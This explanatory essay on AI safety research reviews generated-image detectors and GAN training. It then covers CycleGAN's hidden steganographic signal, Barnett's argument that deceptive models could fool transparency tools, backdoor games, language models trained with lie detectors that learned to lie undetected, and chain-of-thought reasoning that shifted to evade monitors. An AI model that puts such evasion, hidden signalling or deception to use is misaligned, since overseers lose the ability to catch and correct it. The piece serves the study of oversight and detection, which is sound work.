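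The main measure of detector performance was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen generated image a higher score for being generated than a randomly chosen photograph. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%. FOX averaged 96.1% over all 33 generators and 93.4% over the 14 newest. The table compares FOX with DE-FAKE, a 2023 detector designed for text-to-image generators.

| Generator | FOX, AUC | FOX, accuracy | DE-FAKE, AUC |
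|---|---|---|---|
| GigaGAN | 99.8% | 95.2% | 58.9% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 94.9% | 72.9% | 80.0% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 90.7% | 76.3% | 82.6% |
| Adobe Firefly | 90.0% | 58.7% | 84.5% |
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B | 53.6% | 53.8% | 86.5% |

FOX ranked GPT-Image-2 images well, but its accuracy was only 76.3%. A detector that called everything real would have scored 68%, because the test had 474 of these images and 1,000 photographs from each source. Four rival designs trained on the same data as FOX had AUCs from 62.1% to 81.1% on this generator. FOX also ranked Firefly images well, but its threshold was badly placed.

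GigaGAN was trained against a discriminator throughout, yet its images were among the easiest for FOX to detect. FLUX.2 Klein's were the hardest. DE-FAKE did much better on Klein than FOX did, but RINE, another older detector, had an AUC of only 11.9%. RINE picked up a difference between real and generated images, but it usually scored the generated ones as more likely to be real, as did the people who judged White StyleGAN2 faces.

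In the same study, FOX's AUC was 96.7% on the generator ERNIE-Image and 93.0% on its fast version, ERNIE-Image-Turbo. The other four detectors trained on the same data also did worse on the fast version, but two ready-made detectors, DE-FAKE and SIDA, did better. A developer can speed up a model with or without a discriminator, so this pair alone can't show that adversarial distillation hides traces.

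FOX's success depended partly on how its developers chose which version to keep. They compared three ways of fine-tuning DINOv3 and selecting a version. All three reached an AUC of 99.9% on images like those in training, so that test could not distinguish them, but on images from five other generators they ranged from 95.0% to 99.7%. In the best of the three, they selected the version using a separate collection, Chameleon.

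To limit confounds, Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared each generator's images with five collections of photographs separately and averaged the results, so no single collection could dominate a score. But they didn't match the photographs and generated images in size or compression, and they acknowledge that biases in the data may remain.

### What "still detectable" means

Whether a generator's images are still detectable depends on whether the claim concerns a fixed detector, a retrained one or any possible detector.

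Most of the fixed detectors in AIGI-26 failed as released, but FOX still ranked images from nearly all the new generators above photographs. A change of subject can also weaken a fixed detector. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that existing detectors do clearly worse on images full of text. These failures don't show that the images are any closer to photographs.

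Retrained detectors give better evidence about the images themselves. After retraining on a few hundred examples from each generator, several detectors passed 80% on AIGI-26, while people were right only 54% of the time on images from models released since 2025. But retraining requires collecting those examples first, and the gain shrinks when the photographs or files come from other sources. In *Community Forensics* (2025), Park and Owens gathered 2.7 million images from 4,803 models and found that detection improved as they trained on more models, even when the models had similar architectures.

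Experiments can show that some detector can distinguish generated images from photographs, but not that no detector could. An accuracy of 88.5% on a balanced test means that the total variation distance between the two is at least 0.77, apart from sampling error. That distance is between the files in AIGI-26, so it includes any differences in how the researchers processed them.

One detector's failure on a generator doesn't limit how well other detectors can do. On FLUX.2 Klein 9B, FOX was right 53.8% of the time, but DE-FAKE was right 78.4% of the time on the same images. MAFDNet, trained partly on images from the smaller 4B version of Klein, reached 79.6% on new ones.

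## Does training pressure act like an adversary?

The record on GANs makes it possible to examine the claim that rewarding a system for passing an inspection works much like having an adversary design it to look harmless. The argument has four premises:

- Training rewards the system for passing a detector.
- There are several ways to pass.
- Training takes whichever way is easiest to reach.
- That way may hide a flaw from the detector without removing it.

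If all of these conditions hold, a system can end up looking deliberately disguised even though nobody intended it. If it passed an inspection, that would be about as reassuring as if a person had passed after studying how to beat the inspection.

### How the premises hold up for GANs

GAN training clearly rewards a generator for fooling its discriminator, but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. Goebel and colleagues' CycleGAN usually failed to fool its discriminator even late in training, so a flaw in a finished generator's output may be one that its discriminator could still detect.

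There are also several ways to pass the detector. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cut the FID of a set of faces by two thirds by changing which images they included, without improving any of them. In theory, a generator can pass by repeating a long enough list of images or, under standard cryptographic assumptions, by using a pseudorandom generator. If the detector responded to every difference that matters, there would be only one way to pass, but Bai and colleagues could guarantee such a detector only for restricted classes of generator.

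Training changes the weights in small steps that mostly lower the loss, so it tends to find solutions it can reach through a series of small improvements. These are the solutions that are "easiest to reach", and they can be complicated or conspicuous. Someone trying to pass StyleGAN's faces off as photographs would have removed the droplets at once, but training probably couldn't remove them without first making the rest of the face worse.

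The easiest solution can also depend on details unrelated to the detector, such as the last upsampling step in Chandrasegaran and colleagues' generators.

The evidence that training hides flaws is much weaker. Most of the artifacts that forensic detectors use were flaws that training failed to remove, like the checkerboard patterns that Odena and colleagues found in the output of untrained generators. Such flaws can survive even if training hides nothing.

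A human adversary with forensic software would have removed the excess at the highest frequencies, but adversarial training left it in place. If training against a discriminator resembles an adversary, it is a narrow one that targets only what a single detector measures.

A stronger kind of hiding can occur when another part of the training rewards the flaw. Removing the flaw then loses some of that reward, while making it harder to detect may lose almost none. The generator in an ordinary GAN has only one goal, so nothing rewards it for keeping a spectral peak, but CycleGAN has two conflicting goals.

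### CycleGAN's hidden signal

CycleGAN translates between two kinds of picture without needing matched pairs to learn from. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained one on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. (Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.) The system has two generators. F turns a photograph x into a map F(x), and G turns a map into a photograph. Training gives them two goals:

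- **Realism:** F's maps have to pass a discriminator for maps, and G's photographs have to pass one for photographs.
- **Reconstruction:** translating a picture there and back should return the original. For photographs, the penalty is the size of the difference between G(F(x)) and x.

Many different photographs correspond to the same map, because a map doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. If F produced an ordinary map, G would have no way to recover those details. But G recovered them almost perfectly. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed that area as solid grey, but G's reconstruction had the dots in the right places. Chu and colleagues found the same effect with nearly every aerial photograph they tried, and with other kinds of picture.

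When they greatly increased the contrast within each small area of the generated map, regions that had looked blank turned out to contain a fine texture. To find out how G used it, they added random noise z to the map and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

V = average of ‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖

The double bars stand for the total absolute difference between two images. Averaged over 50 photographs, V came close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, or about three of the 256 brightness levels. A person would not notice this noise in the map, but it ruined the reconstruction, and so did saving the map as a JPEG.

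Smoother noise, in which neighbouring pixels changed together, had little effect. G therefore got most of its information about the photograph from faint, fine variation and very little from the visible map.

Faint variation in an image can hold a lot of information. If a generator could raise or lower each of the 196,608 values in a 256 by 256 pixel colour image by one brightness level, it could store one bit per value. That adds up to about 24 kilobytes, roughly the size of a small compressed photograph.

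Chu and colleagues also examined how the signal represented individual objects. They added a tree to a grass field in one photograph, made a second version with the tree somewhere else, and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees. Each change extended far beyond the tree's position, but G could still draw the tree without the distant part. The same change did not always produce a tree when added to the map of a different photograph.

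In a last experiment, they chose a target photograph and an unrelated map, and adjusted the map's pixels until G turned it into the target. For almost any starting map, an adjustment too faint to see was enough. The adjustment needed also shrank as training progressed. G was becoming more sensitive to faint signals, which made it easier for F to send them.

The reconstruction and realism goals together reward F for storing details where the discriminator doesn't respond to them, so nobody had to design the code. Neither goal would have rewarded a hidden signal by itself. Reconstruction rewards F for storing the details, but they could be visible in the map. Realism penalizes visible details, but F would have no reason to store any if that were the only goal.

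The result is less impressive as a disguise. Chu and colleagues did not test whether a stronger discriminator or a forensic detector could find the signal. Schwarz and colleagues found that the discriminators they tested were weak on faint components of an image, so the fine texture of a map was an easy place to hide a signal. A designer who wanted the message to reach G reliably would have chosen a code that survives JPEG compression. *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) reports that other researchers later used CycleGAN to hide information deliberately.

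Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the map's three colours, so that F could store the details there instead of hiding them in the visible map. *StegoGAN* (Wu, 2024) lists other methods that replace the reconstruction goal with a different loss, or that require the translation to stay stable when the input changes slightly.

### Barnett's imaginary GAN

Some AI safety researchers worry about deceptive models, which would behave well during training to pursue other aims afterwards. In 2019, several of them hoped to catch such models with transparency tools, which turn a network's internals into a description that people can understand. Matthew Barnett argued on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that these tools might help little, and used an imaginary GAN to explain why.

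In Barnett's set-up, a tool turns a model into a description, and an overseer uses the description to decide whether the model is deceptive. The description has to be short to be useful, so it leaves things out. If a deceptive model and a harmless one have the same description, the overseer will reach the same verdict on both, however intelligent it is. Barnett worried that a deceptive model that understood the tool could make the description omit the incriminating part.

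Suppose someone tries to help a GAN's discriminator by replacing each image with a tool's report on odd shadows and bad lighting. This helps the generator instead, because it now only has to get the shadows and lighting right. In the earlier earring example, the total variation distance between real and generated faces was 0.1. A report on shadows and lighting contains nothing about earrings, so the distance between the reports is zero and no discriminator can do better than chance. A tool can never increase the distance, because anyone who has the images can run the tool on them.

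Barnett also considered giving the discriminator both the image and the report. He thought the extra input would make its task harder, and that the discriminator could develop its own shadow detector if one were useful. He therefore suggested training the overseer end to end, to go directly from the model to a verdict. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *December 2019 newsletter* quoted a researcher's summary of the worry that any weakness in a transparency tool might turn it into "a detrimental middle-man".

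Later GANs used arrangements close to both of these, and their results only partly support Barnett. Projected GAN's discriminators receive only features from a pretrained network. As Barnett would have predicted, the generated images had flaws that barely affect those features. But people still preferred some of Projected GAN's images to StyleGAN2's, and it trained much faster.

Kumari and colleagues kept the ordinary discriminator, which receives the image, and added pretrained ones. This greatly improved the generated pictures of cats when only 1,000 training photographs were available. The ordinary discriminator could in principle have learned the same features, but it had too few photographs to do so. A tool can evidently help when training data is scarce, as long as the overseer doesn't have to rely on the tool's output alone.

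### Replies to Barnett

Evan Hubinger, whom MIRI had recently hired, agreed that there is little hope of catching a model that is already working out how to fool the tools. He wanted to use the tools throughout training to keep such a model from arising. The tools would then have to work only on models that training might pass through, and they could look for warning signs that come before deception, such as a model starting to plan beyond its immediate task.

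Hubinger thought that anyone who has to judge an arbitrary finished model has already lost. Barnett replied that this was probably false unless the model was much more intelligent than its overseer, and that an overseer trained end to end could become very good at judging models.

Rohin Shah sided with Hubinger in the Alignment Newsletter. In *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*, Shah (2019) wrote that if deception develops slowly, preventing it could be much easier than detecting it in arbitrary models.

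CycleGAN provides a little evidence of slow development, since G became more sensitive to faint signals during training. Anyone who had measured this sensitivity regularly would have had some warning. However, a model's abilities might each grow slowly for harmless reasons and later combine to make deception possible. A tool that tested only for deception might detect nothing until they combined.

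Another participant in the discussion asked what data Barnett would use to train an end-to-end overseer, and why it should generalize to the models that matter. GAN developers know which images are photographs, and the generator supplies as many fakes as they need, but nobody has a comparable collection of deceptive models.

Researchers could build deceptive models for this purpose, but the overseer might learn only what those models have in common, as Wang and colleagues' detector did with ProGAN's images. Barnett acknowledged that his proposal has a related weakness, because nobody can train a human overseer end to end.

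### Where the comparison with GANs breaks down

A generator receives gradients from the discriminator but has no model of its detector. It can't infer that forensic researchers will later examine its images, so it can't prepare for their detectors.

Language models can reason about how people might check their work. Researchers at OpenAI call this metagaming, defined as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task. They reported that it increased across alignment tests, capability tests and games. They don't consider metagaming harmful in itself, but they describe it as a prerequisite for getting around monitoring. A model that does this might adapt to a held-out detector, one not used in its training. The success of held-out detectors on GAN images is therefore weak evidence that such detectors will work on capable language models.

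A GAN's discriminator keeps training along with the generator. If the generator finds a way past it, the discriminator trains on the new images and may soon recognize them. A fixed detector, such as the ones that supplied rewards for RealGen, doesn't update, so a method that gets past it once will continue to work. In this respect, training against a fixed detector probably carries a greater risk of concealment than training a GAN does.

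GANs may overstate training pressure in another respect. Reinforcement learning usually gives a model only a score, not a correction for every pixel as in a GAN, so the model has to find out what passes by trial and error.

The most important difference is what counts as success. People want only images from a generator, so if those images have exactly the same distribution as photographs, no hidden flaw remains. With a language model, developers also care about what it would do in situations that never occurred in training.

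*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known example from a computer game. Training rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A program that runs right and one that seeks the coin behave in the same way until someone moves the coin. Before then, the total variation distance between their behaviour is zero, so no detector can tell them apart from this behaviour alone.

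A model could therefore give only correct answers during training, pass every check, and still have the unwanted property. Finding it would require testing the model in new situations or examining its internals. Nothing in its training required the program in the example to learn the difference, and it wasn't hiding anything.

### Backdoors planted on purpose

A real adversary can choose where to hide something. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) describes research at the Alignment Research Center on adversaries who hide a backdoor in a model. A backdoor is a change that makes the model behave differently when it receives a secret trigger, such as a password, and almost exactly as before on every other input.

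Hilton and colleagues studied backdoors as a game. The attacker builds a backdoored version of an ordinary model. The defender receives a model and one input, and has to decide whether they are the ordinary model with an ordinary input or the backdoored model with its trigger. If the two models are similar enough, a defender with unlimited computing power can win. If the defender has to finish in polynomial time, the attacker can win using cryptography. But the attacker's construction depends on a secret key, and a defender who knew the key could win.

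The attacker in this game can pick a hiding place that no efficient defender can search, whereas training pressure shapes a model without planning ahead. F stored its signal in faint texture, which was easy for training to arrive at, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the signal.

Hilton describes the backdoor game as a worst-case assumption about training. A defence that works against every possible attacker should also work against concealment that arises by itself, as long as the two models are similar enough. But an attacker's success shows only that concealment is possible, not that training would produce it. Much like Hubinger, Hilton suggests examining the training data and monitoring the model during training to see when the backdoor appears.

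### Training with lie detectors

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether training language models with a lie detector makes them honest or teaches them to lie without being caught. The detector classifies an answer as truthful or deceptive from a model's internal activations.

Their motivation was partly economic. In the talk *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* (Cundy, 2025), Cundy said that checking one long record of an AI system's programming work for deception could cost thousands of dollars. Developers might therefore pay for careful checks on a few examples, train a lie detector on them, and use it to decide which other answers to check carefully.

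Cundy and Gleave simulated this arrangement with about 65,000 conversations, each of which had a truthful reply and a deceptive one. They trained the detector on 5% of the conversations and used it to label the rest. If it flagged a reply, a careful labeller would check it and penalize a lie. Otherwise the reply went to a cheap labeller, who preferred lies because they sounded better. The labels reflected these rewards:

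- 2 for a lie that the detector missed
- 1 for the truth
- −1 for a lie that the detector caught

The detector influenced the models only through these labels. The results depended heavily on the detector's accuracy and on the training method. With GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, a second network trained on the labels scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. With DPO, the model learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without generating new ones during training. The table shows three of the trained models.

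| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, models became overwhelmingly deceptive when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. The rewards alone don't explain why the threshold is so high. If a detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns on average

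2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

For this to exceed the 1 it would earn for telling the truth, t must be below one third. If t is 57%, indiscriminate lying would earn 0.29. The model that lied 93% of the time must therefore have learned to favour lies that the detector missed, and Cundy and Gleave confirmed that such models evaded it with very high probability.

With DPO, fewer than 25% of answers were deceptive at realistic levels of detector accuracy. Cundy and Gleave suggested that these models could learn roughly how often deceptive answers were labelled as better, but got little feedback on which of their own answers would get past the detector.

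A penalty for moving away from an honest reference model also affected how often the model lied. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought the deception rate close to zero, while with a weak one about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty mattered much less, apparently because undetected lies were so rare in the labels that the scoring network didn't learn to reward them. With either the strong penalty or the better detector, an undetected lie still earned more than the truth, but training didn't lead the model to that strategy. Which behavior training reaches most easily depends on where a model starts and how often it comes across a loophole.

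The deceptive models still showed some traces of deception. Many answers from the model trained with the 57% detector scored below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. This resembles the GAN detectors that ranked images well but had a badly placed threshold.

The experiment is closer to CycleGAN than to an ordinary GAN, because one part of the training rewarded lies while another penalized only the lies the detector caught. If the cheap labellers had preferred the truth, the model would have gained nothing from an undetected lie.

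Cundy and Gleave advised developers who train with lie detectors to use one that catches more than 90% of lies, keep the model close to an honest reference, and add a held-out monitor to check for evasion. The GAN results suggest that this monitor should rely on different features from the training detector, because outputs that fooled one detector were most likely to fool others that shared its features.

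They used a single set of conversations. Their models had at most 8 billion weights and had all already gone through training that encouraged honesty. They found no clear trend with model size. Larger models might learn to exploit a detector from fewer examples of its mistakes, but lie detectors also tend to work better on larger models.

### Training with monitors of written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can use a second model to monitor this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat on a task. According to Cundy and Gleave, the reasoning changed in ways that avoided triggering the monitor.

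Here too, two parts of the training conflicted, because cheating could still earn the task reward while the monitor penalized only cheating that was visible in the reasoning. Baker and colleagues used the monitor directly in reinforcement learning and reserved the correct labels for evaluation, whereas Cundy and Gleave used some correct labels in training. Because of this difference, comparing the two experiments can't show whether lies or reasoning are easier to conceal.

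OpenAI has a policy against grading a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, because of results like these. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company did this by mistake in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear reduction in how well monitors worked on those models, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would make monitoring less reliable.

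An outside assessment, Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic for similar mistakes. It warns that later models could partly inherit obscured reasoning if developers start their training with an affected model's reasoning.

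The damage may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. This stage uses no monitor, so it creates no new pressure to evade one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three.

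Reasoning can also become harder to monitor even when no detector is used in training. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study from OpenAI, found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture helped models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could make models better at controlling what they wrote. The researchers described their measures of both abilities as imperfect but expected monitoring to become harder as models grow more capable.
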